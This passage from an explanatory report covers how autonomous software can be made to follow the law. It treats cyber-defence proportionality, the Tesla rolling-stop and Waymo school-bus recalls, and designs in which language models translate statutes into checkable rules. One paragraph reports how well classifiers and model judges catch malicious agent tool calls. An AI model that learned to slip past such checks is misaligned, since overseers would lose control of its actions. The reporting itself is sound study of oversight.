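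Proportionality also depends on which body of law applies. As Margulies explains, self-defence must fit the aim of stopping the attack. A countermeasure, which a state takes in response to another state's breach of international law, should aim to persuade that state to comply. Suppose the attack ends after an hour and the program keeps the server disabled for a week. The remaining days do nothing to stop the attack, but they might lawfully pressure a state that still refuses to meet its obligations. The program would have to classify the response as self-defence or a countermeasure before it could judge whether the response was proportionate.

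Margulies worries that an overly strict test would reward whoever attacks first. He would give the victim state some deference, which he calls a "margin of appreciation", if it has taken feasible precautions. The state can take many of these outside the critical seconds, such as mapping an adversary's network before any attack and helping to repair accidental damage afterwards. It may also need flexibility about whether to give notice of a countermeasure. This approach would let lawyers do more of their work in advance, which suits a fixed rule layer. But Margulies presents the duty to take precautions in self-defence and countermeasures partly as a proposal for how the law should develop, so a state that takes them cannot count on receiving deference.

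### What a fast wrong answer costs

A state cannot excuse an unlawful response by saying that its software acted too quickly for anyone to stop it. According to Haataja, a state can violate another's sovereignty, or the ban on the use of force, unintentionally, including through a programming error. Only the rule against intervention, which forbids coercing a state in its own affairs, requires intent. If Chaos disabled the hospital's server and did serious enough damage, state A would be responsible, and state B might retaliate before either government had established what happened.

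Faster checks by models tend to be less accurate. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, a small classifier took about a quarter of a second and raised no false alarms, but caught only 8% to 10% of malicious tool calls. The five language models used as judges caught at least 93%, but wrongly blocked up to 36% of harmless calls. Two-stage checks raised fewer false alarms than single language-model judges, but took 2.8 to 3 seconds. For a program that blocks traffic into an electricity network, that delay may be too long during an attack, but a false alarm could cut off an operator who needs access.

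A fixed rule can produce wrong decisions faster than software that reasons about each case, and it repeats the mistake in every similar case. When Yu and colleagues replayed recorded conversations, they found that their airline rules would refuse cabin upgrades on the same flights, although the policy allowed them. The hand-written rules they used for comparison contained the same error, so comparing the two sets had not revealed it.

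The harm an error does depends heavily on whether anyone can undo it. An operator can lift a mistaken block on an address within minutes, but restoring a damaged machine abroad is harder. Makers can therefore let a fixed rule block an address for ten minutes without a person's approval, but require approval for any action beyond the state's own network. For software that does operate abroad, Haataja suggests limits on where it can spread and a date after which it erases itself, both of which are simple enough to encode beforehand.

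## What driverless cars show about following the law in use

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations, benchmarks and proofs. Road vehicles also have a public record of breaking the law in use, because police officers, other drivers and cameras on school buses film them, and because companies that recall a product in the United States must explain the defect to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Companies usually fix recalled driving software with a remote update rather than at a garage.

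### Systems that learn to drive

Many driving systems learn much of their behaviour from recordings of traffic, and this learned behaviour does not depend on a fixed rule layer or on the software reading the law. Tesla moved in this direction in 2024 with version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD). According to its release notes, a single neural network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, combines learned components with behaviour that its engineers specify, and it does not publish the details.

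The record of driverless cars can show how hard it is to find out why a car broke a rule, correct the fault, and confirm that the correction worked. The makers of any design have to do all three. The record can't show whether a fixed rule layer works better than software that interprets the law.

The FSD that Tesla sells to private owners is a driver-assistance system. According to Captive International's *Red light for Tesla as US regulators start autonomous vehicle investigation* (2025), Tesla classes it as Level 2, or partial automation, so a human driver has to supervise it and remains responsible for the driving. Waymo's cars are Level 4 and need no driver within their permitted area.

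### Tesla's rolling stop

On 20 October 2020, Tesla sent a small group of customers a software release that let their cars pass a stop sign without stopping. It applied at all-way stops, which are junctions where every road has a stop sign. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla listed the conditions that all had to be met:

1. The driver had enabled the function in the settings.
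2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph (2.5 metres per second).
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility was sufficient.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

This static encoding was unusually readable, but it encoded what many drivers do instead of what the law requires. Most states require a full stop, as The Drive pointed out. The conditions could protect people only if the car correctly recognised the all-way stop, the speed limits and everyone nearby. Words such as "relevant" and "sufficient" needed further tests, which the filing does not give.

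Tesla disclosed the function to drivers, who saw a notice that the car might perform rolling stops when they selected the "Average" or "Assertive" driving profile. The Drive reports that several Twitter users drew NHTSA's attention to it. Tesla's own chronology starts later, with meetings on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function with the agency. On 20 January Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars, and it planned to disable the function through an over-the-air update starting in early February.

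Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries that the function had caused. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that there were "no safety issues", since the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear (Insurance Journal, 2022). NHTSA judged that entering the junction without stopping could increase the risk of a collision. Because its power to order recalls depends on a safety defect, the agency did not have to decide whether any driver had broken state law.

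The remedy removed the function but did not prevent every failure to stop. In February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with FSD Beta, and Fortune (2023) lists not coming to a complete stop among the behaviours that NHTSA described. Deleting a written permission prevents the software from using it, but the car can still fail to stop because it misses the sign or misjudges its own speed.

### Waymo and the school buses

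American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. The bus signals this with flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out from its side. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with nobody inside to supervise it stopped for such a bus in Atlanta, then drove around the front of it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car passed close to children getting off and then passed the extended stop arm on the other side.

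NHTSA learned of the incident from the press and opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency had only one report, but Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so it considered it highly likely that there had been others.

Waymo's engineers were already investigating a rise in such events. They found that two of the software's requirements conflicted, as the company explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The car should stay still for a school bus, but it should also avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include school buses. While waiting, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

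Waymo has not published the code, but the notation used earlier for the solid white line can express the conflict:

```
r1:   stop-arm-out       ⇒  Forbidden(proceed)
r2:   impeding-priority  ⇒  Obligatory(proceed)
r2 > r1
```

The features behind r2 had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. It began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. Under the new predictions, `impeding-priority` became true at stopped school buses. The order of priority had apparently been wrong all along, and an update to a different part of the system exposed the error.

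A lawyer who read those three lines would immediately object to the last one, which is an argument for readable rules. Tests on the older software could easily have missed the problem, because r2 rarely or never applied in the cases that mattered. But the lawyer could object only if somebody had written the priority down in one place, and a system with learned parts may have it spread across several.

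Waymo wrote in its filing that the software "reasoned" that it should proceed. This was a calculation about traffic flow, and nothing in Waymo's description suggests that the software took the law on school buses into account.

On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a software fix ahead of its normal schedule. Between 5 and 17 November it updated all the affected vehicles so that they no longer prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped for the bus. It filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software.

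The reported numbers of violations differ because they cover different places and dates.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 12 | Citations that Waymo linked to the defect, from 25 September to 14 November 2025 |
| 19 | Violations that the Austin school district in Texas had recorded by December 2025 |
| 23 | Violations that the same district had recorded by late January 2026 |
| 9 | Violations that Atlanta's schools recorded between May 2025 and late January 2026 |

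The last two figures come from *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). The August release can't have caused any of the Atlanta violations that happened before August.

### After the update

Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the Austin district wrote on 20 November that Waymo's cars had committed five violations that month after the company's updates. Some of those cars may not yet have had the new software, which did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November. That delay does not explain violations in January. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that by 23 January the cars had committed at least four violations since the update.

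The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, opened its own investigation that day. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an incident on 12 January. An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus coming the other way. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, a person who advises cars in difficulty: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

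This failure differs from the one in the recall filing. In the autumn, the car stopped for the bus but then gave another aim priority. In January, it was unsure of a fact, and a human gave it the wrong answer. A fixed rule layer with r1 at the top would have prevented the first error, provided the car had recognised the stop arm. It would not have prevented the second, even if its rules had been proved, because `stop-arm-out` would have been set to false.

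A wrong answer from one assistant could be an isolated mistake or a sign that the question was badly designed. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published the report in March. It expected the whole investigation to take 12 to 14 months, which would mean a result in early 2027.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning had human drivers. Waymo has said it is confident that its cars do better than people around school buses, citing more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. But people drive far more cars past those buses than Waymo does, so a fair comparison requires the rate of violations per encounter, which these totals do not give.

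On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the problem. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had updated every affected vehicle. NHTSA also wants to establish what caused the incidents.

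Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A citation also requires somebody to record the violation and report it to the police. Austin's buses have cameras that film passing cars, and a district without them would send in fewer reports even if the cars broke the law just as often.

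### Finding the cause, correcting it and confirming the correction

Tesla could state the cause of the rolling stop immediately, because its engineers had written the function on purpose. Waymo had not intended its cars to pass school buses, so its engineers had to work back from a rise in violations to a change in a prediction method. They still found the cause within about six weeks of the release reaching most of the fleet. Companies can evidently trace some faults in partly learned systems, at least when a fault starts with a particular release and the company has recordings from every car.

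An outside investigator has a harder job. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each incident, with synchronised images of the car's planned paths and its predictions of how others would move. It also asked for a brief explanation of the decision-making behind every potential violation. From those images, an investigator could see, for example, that the car expected the bus to pull out, but she would still depend on Waymo's account of why that expectation made the car move off.

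NHTSA also asked whether Waymo believed its approach complied with each applicable law on school buses, on what basis, and whether the approach varied from place to place. A company with a fixed rule layer could answer by handing over its rules for each state, while a company whose car had learned to stop for buses would have to cite the car's behaviour as evidence.

Both companies could correct their software quickly once they decided to. Tesla only had to disable a function. Waymo changed a priority and began sending out the update six days after its safety committee approved it. A correction like this reaches every car in the fleet, which police enforcement could not achieve with human drivers.

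Tesla could easily confirm the result in one respect, since anyone with the code could check that the function was off. Waymo had the harder task of showing that its cars now stayed still at school buses, whatever might cause them to move. It reported validating the update before release. That validation may well have shown that the conflict over priority vehicles was gone, but it could not have revealed a wrong answer from a remote assistant two months later.

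Experience on the road can fill that gap if someone counts the failures. Waymo has said that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If the number were 2,000 (an invented figure), Waymo would need 15 weeks of term time to accumulate the 30,000 violation-free encounters that would show, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below 1 in 10,000. The company would also have to detect every violation, including any in which the car failed to notice the bus.

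A company can keep its cars out of the situation while the evidence accumulates, and a regulator can force it to. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after several had entered active construction zones, and Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the country. Waymo had already notified NHTSA in June of a recall over freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). In November it filed another, for closed freeway lanes, and had not finished a remedy when it announced the recall.

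The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes another recall from the same week. A Waymo car followed a police officer's directions at a junction, something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and the car was involved in a collision. Software that obeys an officer's signal also has to determine how long the signal applies once the officer is out of view, and a developer who encoded only "obey the officer" would not have settled that.

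### The investigation of Tesla's newer software

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using Tesla's FSD, both the "Supervised" versions and the earlier "Beta" ones. The initial count was 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries (Carrier Management, 2025). In six reports, a car ran a red light at a junction and then collided with other vehicles. In others, cars drove into opposing lanes or crossed double yellow lines.

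Because a human is supposed to supervise the car, NHTSA also planned to assess what warning the system gave of its next move and whether the driver had time to respond. In some incidents, the car apparently changed into an oncoming lane with little notice. A driver can be legally responsible for such a manoeuvre without having had a realistic chance to stop it, so human supervision is a weak substitute for software that follows the rules.

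Several of the red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA worked with the state's police and transport authority to find out whether the incidents were repeatable, and Tesla took action to address the problem there, according to *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ software under investigation for traffic safety violations*. If Tesla's correction was specific to that junction, the software could still make the same error at similar traffic lights elsewhere.

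On 3 December 2025 NHTSA sent Tesla a formal list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA gathers facts before deciding whether to begin a fuller engineering analysis. The letter refers to manoeuvres that "may constitute" violations but does not find that the software was defective.

A separate and much smaller inquiry concerns Tesla's driverless taxis, which have no supervising driver. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner supplied links to three videos. NHTSA has to decide whether to grant the petition before it investigates the alleged defect. A posted speed limit is about as precise as traffic law gets, so a confirmed violation would be hard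 to attribute to vague wording, although the software would still have to know when the school zone was active.

### What the law asks of the vehicle

American recall law asks whether a product is unreasonably dangerous. Some newer laws on automated vehicles deal directly with obedience to traffic rules.

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow vehicles without a driver in approved areas. The vehicle must be able to follow the traffic rules for driving by itself. If it can't continue without breaking one, it must enter a minimal-risk state, normally by stopping in a safe place. It may then propose a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor", who can approve it. The vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre ordered by the supervisor if it would endanger people.

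A German car that could pass an obstacle only by illegally crossing a solid line would therefore stop and ask. The duty to refuse a dangerous order is also relevant to the Austin case, but there the assistant answered a question of fact rather than giving an order, and a vehicle that accepts a false answer has no grounds to refuse.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 accepts some risk that a self-driving vehicle will break traffic law. To be authorised as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally", and the Act defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government was gathering evidence for those principles and planned to have the whole scheme in force in the second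 half of 2027.

"Careful and competent" is what lawyers call a standard, and it can require more than obeying each rule. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near her school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison starts when the child appears, but a careful driver who saw children and a crossing guard at the start of the school day might already have been driving more slowly, even if 17 mph was within the limit.

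California's approach starts from individual violations. A ticket for a moving violation goes to the driver, and a driverless car has none. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when they see its car break a traffic law in autonomous mode. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls the manufacturer's permit. The notices should produce a more regular record than press reports and school bus cameras, though an officer still has to see the violation.

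None of the three prescribes a design, so a maker could try to satisfy any of them with a fixed rule layer, a trained planner or a model that reads the law. A company can estimate by testing whether a trained planner poses an "acceptably low risk", even if nobody can read the planner's rules. But the German duty to stop when continuing would be unlawful is harder to meet with such a planner, because the vehicle has to recognise that its only remaining option would break a rule. A planner that has only learned to imitate lawful driving has no separate test for that, so its makers would probably have to add one.

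## Designs that combine fixed rules with legal reasoning

A maker who adds a separate legal test to a trained planner, as the German duty to stop would probably require, combines two designs. Other combinations divide the legal work between fixed rules and a language model. The model can draft the rules before use, decide only how vague terms apply during use, or produce the whole legal argument, which then goes through a fixed check.

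### A model drafts the rules and people approve them

In the first combination, a language model does the translation that developers otherwise do by hand, and the result is an ordinary rule layer. For the solid line, the work could go like this:

1. The makers give a model paragraph 9 of the Regulations and a list of atoms that the car's software can evaluate. The model writes r1, r2 and a rule for each of the other seven purposes.
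2. A second model translates the same text independently.
3. A program searches for situations in which the two drafts give different answers. Suppose it finds that they disagree when the gap is too narrow and the van is stationary, but its driver is back in the cab.
4. A lawyer decides that case, and the developers correct the draft that got it wrong.
5. The lawyer approves the final version, and the rule layer enforces it until people approve another.

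The encoding is static because nothing in the car interprets the paragraph. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, built the comparison in steps 2 and 3. They had nine language models translate ten provisions of EU law into trees of yes-or-no conditions. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, also matched the conditions across the trees, and a solver listed the combinations of facts on which two trees disagreed. The trees disagreed on at least one case in about half of the 304 pairs that overlapped enough to compare. How much structure two trees shared hardly predicted how many cases they disagreed on, so a lawyer cannot assume that two similar-looking drafts have the same effect.

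The method then turns selected cases into short stories for a lawyer to decide. One is about a system that infers people's race from their faces for the police. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits the system under four models' trees but not under four others, because the trees encode two readings of the exception for law enforcement. Commentators on the Act disagree about the same point. Another case revealed a plain mistake in one model's tree, which required two conditions where either was enough. But the comparison cannot reveal an error that both drafts share, and the drafts of the same provision also shared an error.

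*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), which works with Texas statutes, describes a check that translates a formal rule back into English and then into logic again. The check misses errors that affect both translations in the same way. It also handles each rule in isolation, so it can lose definitions and conditions in other sections.

### How accurately models translate law

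The best results come from tax forms. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, gave seven models US tax forms with their official instructions and had each model write a program with one function for every computed cell. They then ran the programs on returns that accountants had prepared. For the 2025 tax year, the program GPT-6 wrote in a single pass got 95% of the returns entirely right, the highest score of the seven. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 52.5%, and the small Qwen 3.6 8B got none right. After the models repaired functions that had failed on a separate set of returns, GPT-6 reached 100% and GPT-5.5 rose from 17.5% to 95%.

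GPT-6 got at most 66% of returns right, even with web search, when it worked out each one directly from the instructions instead of writing a program. Judging by the percentages, the two tests probably used slightly different numbers of returns, but the gap in scores is large. For law this precise, having a model write the rules into a program once seems better than having it reason through every case.

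Mistakes could remain in rarely used branches of the code despite the perfect score, because the test returns exercised only about 73% of the branches. Han and colleagues also sampled 50 cells from Opus 5.5's program and used an AI agent to try to prove that they matched a reference program written by people. The agent proved 43 equivalent and found differences in the other seven. Six were the model's errors, and the seventh was an error in the reference program, which gave certain widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 in the instructions.

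Models translate rules less accurately when the rules leave more unstated. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, translate 20 rules from German court decisions on the solid white line into logic. The model got 12 right with 19 worked examples, and 15 right with a prompt that made it identify the actors and conditions and describe the scene before writing any logic. It often left vague terms undefined. For example, it wrote `safe_distance(Vehicle, FrontVehicle)` without specifying what distance was safe, so a person would still have to choose the figure.

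Missing rules can be more dangerous than wrong ones. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) compares models' translations of an Australian telecommunications code with 52 rules written by experts. At best, 81% of the rules that a model wrote matched an expert's rule, and 69% of the experts' rules appeared in a model's output. These two figures come from different set-ups, the models are now old, and the scoring penalised some extra rules that the text justified. One translation listed four conditions under which a company may close a complaint, but left out the rule that the company must otherwise keep it open. In the van example, this would be like writing r2 without r1. Because the rules permit whatever they don't prohibit, the car could then cross any solid line, and a reviewer who compared r2 with the Regulations would find nothing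 wrong with it.

Reviewing a draft may still be much quicker than writing one. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder can encode only four or five pages a day.

Asking the person who wrote a requirement to check its translation into a formula helps a great deal. In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), which concerns technical requirements for machines, not law, the strongest models translated about 89% of requirements correctly in one attempt. Accuracy rose to between 98.0% and 99.2% when the system turned each formula back into ordinary language and checked it against what the writer had meant. Developers cannot check legal rules this way because they cannot ask Parliament what it meant by a word such as "necessary". *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) criticises earlier work for treating verification mainly as a technical problem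 when it is also a legal one.

### Fixed rules for clear terms and a model for vague ones

The second combination keeps the rule layer but lets a model supply the facts that depend on judgement. Behind the van, it would work as follows:

1. Fixed tests check that the van is stationary, that the gap is too narrow, and that no road user is within a set distance in the opposite lane. If any test fails, the layer refuses the crossing without consulting the model.
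2. If all of them pass, the layer asks the model whether it is necessary to cross now. It supplies a description of the scene and the lawyers' guidance.
3. The model answers "yes", "no" or "unsure". Only "yes" makes the atom `necessary` true.
4. The layer applies r1 and r2 as before.

The fixed tests limit the harm a bad answer can do. If the model accepts a late passenger as a reason to cross, the car crosses unlawfully into a lane that appears empty, but it does not pull out in front of a motorcycle its sensors have detected. The model's reading of "necessary" may still change with the wording of the question. A partly vague term such as "safe" may need both a fixed test and the model's judgment, with a fixed minimum distance that the model can increase in fog.

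In the method of Constant and colleagues, a Bayesian network estimates from evidence whether each criterion in the model-drafted decision path applies, and the path then gives the legal consequence. Their example is section 38750(b) of the California Vehicle Code, which lets manufacturers test autonomous cars on public roads under certain conditions, including a licensed driver in the driver's seat and $5 million of insurance or its equivalent. Constant and colleagues want the car to stop or alert the authorities if any condition is not met.

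They work through one criterion, whether the car is on a public road. The calculation starts with a probability of 0.3. Map data then supports the criterion, with a likelihood of 0.8 if the road is public and 0.2 if it is not. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

```
(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2)  =  0.63
```

Evidence from the car's sensors, with likelihoods of 0.55 and 0.45, raises the probability to 0.68. Anyone can inspect each step. Constant and colleagues suggest basing the starting probability on past court decisions, so for the van it could reflect how courts had treated drivers who waited about as long.

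This design is a sketch with illustrative numbers. The paper reports neither a decision path that a model generated from the section nor a test in a car. The evidence that models can draft such paths comes from an earlier study, in which GPT-4 drafted paths for 40 legal articles. Reviewers rated the model's version as equal to or better than a human's for 60% of the articles. In 90% of cases, they thought it could serve as a basis with slight changes at most. Constant and colleagues expect that an expert would probably have to verify each path, but they also suggest that the manufacturer would not need to send out an update when the law changes. These claims seem hard to reconcile, since the expert's corrections would still have to reach the cars.

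Even the small example contains a problem of interpretation. The paper lists being on a public road as one of the conditions for operating the car, but in its sample explanation a car refuses to start because it is probably on a public road. The probability of being on a public road is the same whether that permits or prevents operation, so calculating it correctly would not reveal the mistake.

The makers must also decide how probable it has to be that an action is lawful before the software takes it. Constant and colleagues propose the standard used in civil cases, that something is more likely than not, and leave open whether the public would accept it. That standard seems too low for entering the oncoming lane, because it would allow a crossing that has only a 51% chance of being lawful.

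### Free reasoning with a fixed check

In the third combination, the planner reads the law and reasons about it without a fixed list of tests. Before it acts, it must submit a statement in a set form. For the van, the statement might contain:

- **Action:** cross the solid line now.
- **Rule:** paragraph 9, the exception for passing a stationary vehicle.
- **Facts:** the van has not moved for 40 seconds, the gap is 1.7 metres wide, and the opposite lane is empty for 150 metres.
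- **Conclusion:** crossing is safe and necessary.

A fixed checker confirms that the rule exists and applies on this road, compares each fact with the sensor record, and checks that the statement addresses every condition in the exception. It cannot determine whether these facts make the crossing "necessary". The statement may also omit a relevant fact, such as that the van driver is climbing back into her cab. The makers can require every statement to mention certain facts, but only those they have thought of.

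Whether the written reasons caused the action matters less here than in an ordinary audit. If the stated rule and facts are correct and complete, the crossing is lawful whatever led the planner to propose it, unless its legality depends on its purpose. The statement also gives an investigator specific claims to question. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) argues that people should be able to question an automated vehicle on the same grounds as a human driver.

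### From a legal conclusion to a robot's plan

All three combinations produce a verdict that must then limit what the machine does. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, tested this step on a simulated robot arm. The arm pushes a 9 cm cube across a grid of nine cells, each 13.3 cm wide, to the opposite side. The cube may enter the centre cell only when a sign is green. Visiting a yellow check-in cell turns the sign green, or red if the cube has already passed through the centre.

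The researchers wrote the rules by hand in defeasible deontic logic, so a logic program does the "legal reasoning" of the title and the encoding is static. The system chooses each push in four steps:

1. A world model, which is a neural network that predicts the results of actions, predicts how the scene would look after each possible push.
2. Small trained programs called probes extract the cube's position and the sign's colour from the model's internal data.
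3. The logic program applies the rules to those facts and determines what is forbidden, required or permitted.
4. The planner builds a tree of possible pushes and discards any that would put the cube in a forbidden place. The arm carries out the first push of the plan it selects, and the process starts again.

The researchers compared this planner, which they call "social", with two others over 400 runs each. The "realistic" planner ignored the law, and the "deviant" one weighed violations against progress and could accept a violation if the progress was great enough. The social planner kept the whole cube out of forbidden cells in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as the realistic one. But it reached the goal in only 66.2% of runs, compared with 99.8% for the realistic planner and 95.8% for the deviant one. The rules themselves caused much of this loss. When the sign is red, one rule requires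 the cube to be in the centre and another forbids it, and a third requires the arm to stay still when rules conflict in this way.

The planner responded to changes in the law. When the centre was forbidden, it moved the cube there in 7.4% of the decisions where it could have, compared with 53.5% when the sign was green. In a second experiment, the researchers added a rule during each run that required the cube to return to its starting cell. The cube was in the centre when the rule was added in 152 of the 400 runs, and in 112 of those a green sign had allowed it there until the new rule revoked the permission. With a duty to leave the centre, the cube was out by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs. A traffic law that took effect while a car was halfway across a line would need a similar transitional rule.

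Waldner and colleagues identify two gaps that reduced compliance. The first, which they call the grounding isomorphism gap, is between the world and the legal terms. The predicted position of the cube was off by 3.1 cm on average, and by at least 19 cm, more than the width of a cell, in the worst 1% of pushes. When given the true positions from the simulator, the same planner complied with the same rules in 93% of runs. Adding a 4 cm safety margin around the cube raised the social planner's compliance to 88.7%, and the planner also reached the goal more often.

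The second gap, the ontological isomorphism gap, lies between the verdict and the limit on the robot's movement. A ban on entering a cell is ambiguous because it could apply to the centre of the cube or to all of it, and to the cube's whole path or only to the places where it stops. The researchers scored the same runs of the social planner under each interpretation of the ban on the centre cell.

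| What must stay out of the cell | Along the whole path | Only when at rest |
|---|---|---|
| The cube's centre | 94.8% | 97.8% |
| Every part of the cube | 65.5% | 83.3% |

An engineer's choice of interpretation could therefore change the measured compliance by 32 percentage points even if the robot's behaviour stayed the same. Courts have had to settle a similar question for the solid line. One of the German rules that Zin and colleagues used prohibits a vehicle's body or cargo from projecting over a solid centre line, and another exempts some properly stored cargo.

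The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while the planner took 12.5 seconds per push, which would be far too slow for a car in traffic. The system logged the rule, the facts and the verdict for each decision. By comparing the log with the true positions, the researchers could tell whether a failure came from the reasoning or from perception.

### When the software cannot settle the question

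Each combination will meet cases it cannot decide. The approved rules may not cover the situation, the model may return "unsure", or the checker may reject the planner's statement. If no operator is present, the software still has to do something.

Stopping worked well enough on the grid, where nothing else was moving, but on a road it can itself be unlawful. Another of the German rules forbids a driver to stop on a carriageway with a solid white line if this obstructs other traffic or leaves less than 3 metres between the vehicle and the line. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is in a lane 3.5 metres wide, with an empty road ahead, and halts because its software cannot interpret a sign. Even tight against the kerb, it leaves only 1.7 metres. The lane would have to be at least 4.8 metres wide for the stop to be lawful. The best of the three translation methods that Zin and colleagues tested mistranslated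 this rule, so a car using an unreviewed translation might treat the stop as lawful.

The software can **take the most restrictive reading** of a rule. This is easy to apply to a single prohibition, but it can leave a vehicle stuck. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) describes a robotic car that will not cross a continuous line to pass an unloading truck. The paper argues that in practice nobody would blame a driver who crossed safely after a reasonable wait. The approach also fails when two provisions conflict. Behind a stopped vehicle, the strictest reading of the exception to the line rule forbids crossing, and the strictest reading of the ban on stopping forbids waiting.

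**Deferring the action** helps if the facts may change or a person will become available. The car could slow down 100 metres before the van, which may have left by the time the car arrives. An agent that pays suppliers could hold a doubtful payment until a lawyer is at work. But if the law sets a deadline, deferring past it is a breach.

None of these is right for every case, so the makers should combine them in their ranking of fallbacks. The car might first slow down, then wait if an exception to the ban on stopping applies, and otherwise pull into the nearest lawful space. If every option breaks a rule, the car should take the one that endangers people least. Manas and colleagues describe systems that record when an exception justified a manoeuvre that broke a basic rule, and the car should log its fallbacks in the same way.

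Defeasible deontic logic can express a fallback as a second duty that takes effect once the first is broken:

```
r4:   solid  ⇒  Obligatory(not stop)  ⊗  Obligatory(clear the lane)
```

The sign ⊗ means "failing that", and the duty to leave the centre cell in the robot experiment had this form. In the main experiment, it took effect 129 times for the social planner, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the forbidden cell. A car with the same fault might swerve towards the kerb to correct a violation it had not committed.

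### Matching the design to the law

The table shows which combination best suits each kind of law or action, and the weaknesses that come with it.

| Law or action | Most suitable combination | Reason | Inherited weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise rules, such as tax tables | A model drafts, people approve | Tests can show whether the translation is right | The model may omit a rule, and the rule layer will act on false facts |
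| Vague standards, such as "necessary" | Fixed rules, with a model for vague terms | The model can consider facts that nobody listed, within fixed limits | The model's answers may be inconsistent, and the limits may not suit the case |
| Frequently changed law | Free reasoning with a fixed check | The planner can use a new text at once | The planner may misread the text, and the checker cannot judge its interpretation |
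| Irreversible actions | A model drafts, people approve, and the layer refuses doubtful cases | People can find errors before the software acts | Reviewers may miss errors that all drafts share, and the layer will refuse some lawful actions |

A single decision can fall into several rows. Whether the car may cross the solid line depends on the vague word "necessary", and a collision during the crossing would be irreversible. The makers could use a model to assess whether crossing is necessary while the car waits, and use only approved rules once it has begun to cross.

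Changes in the law don't always require free reasoning either. Tax rules change every year, but a company can have a model draft the software's new rules and test them before the filing season. Free reasoning is attractive mainly when the law changes faster than people can review the drafts.
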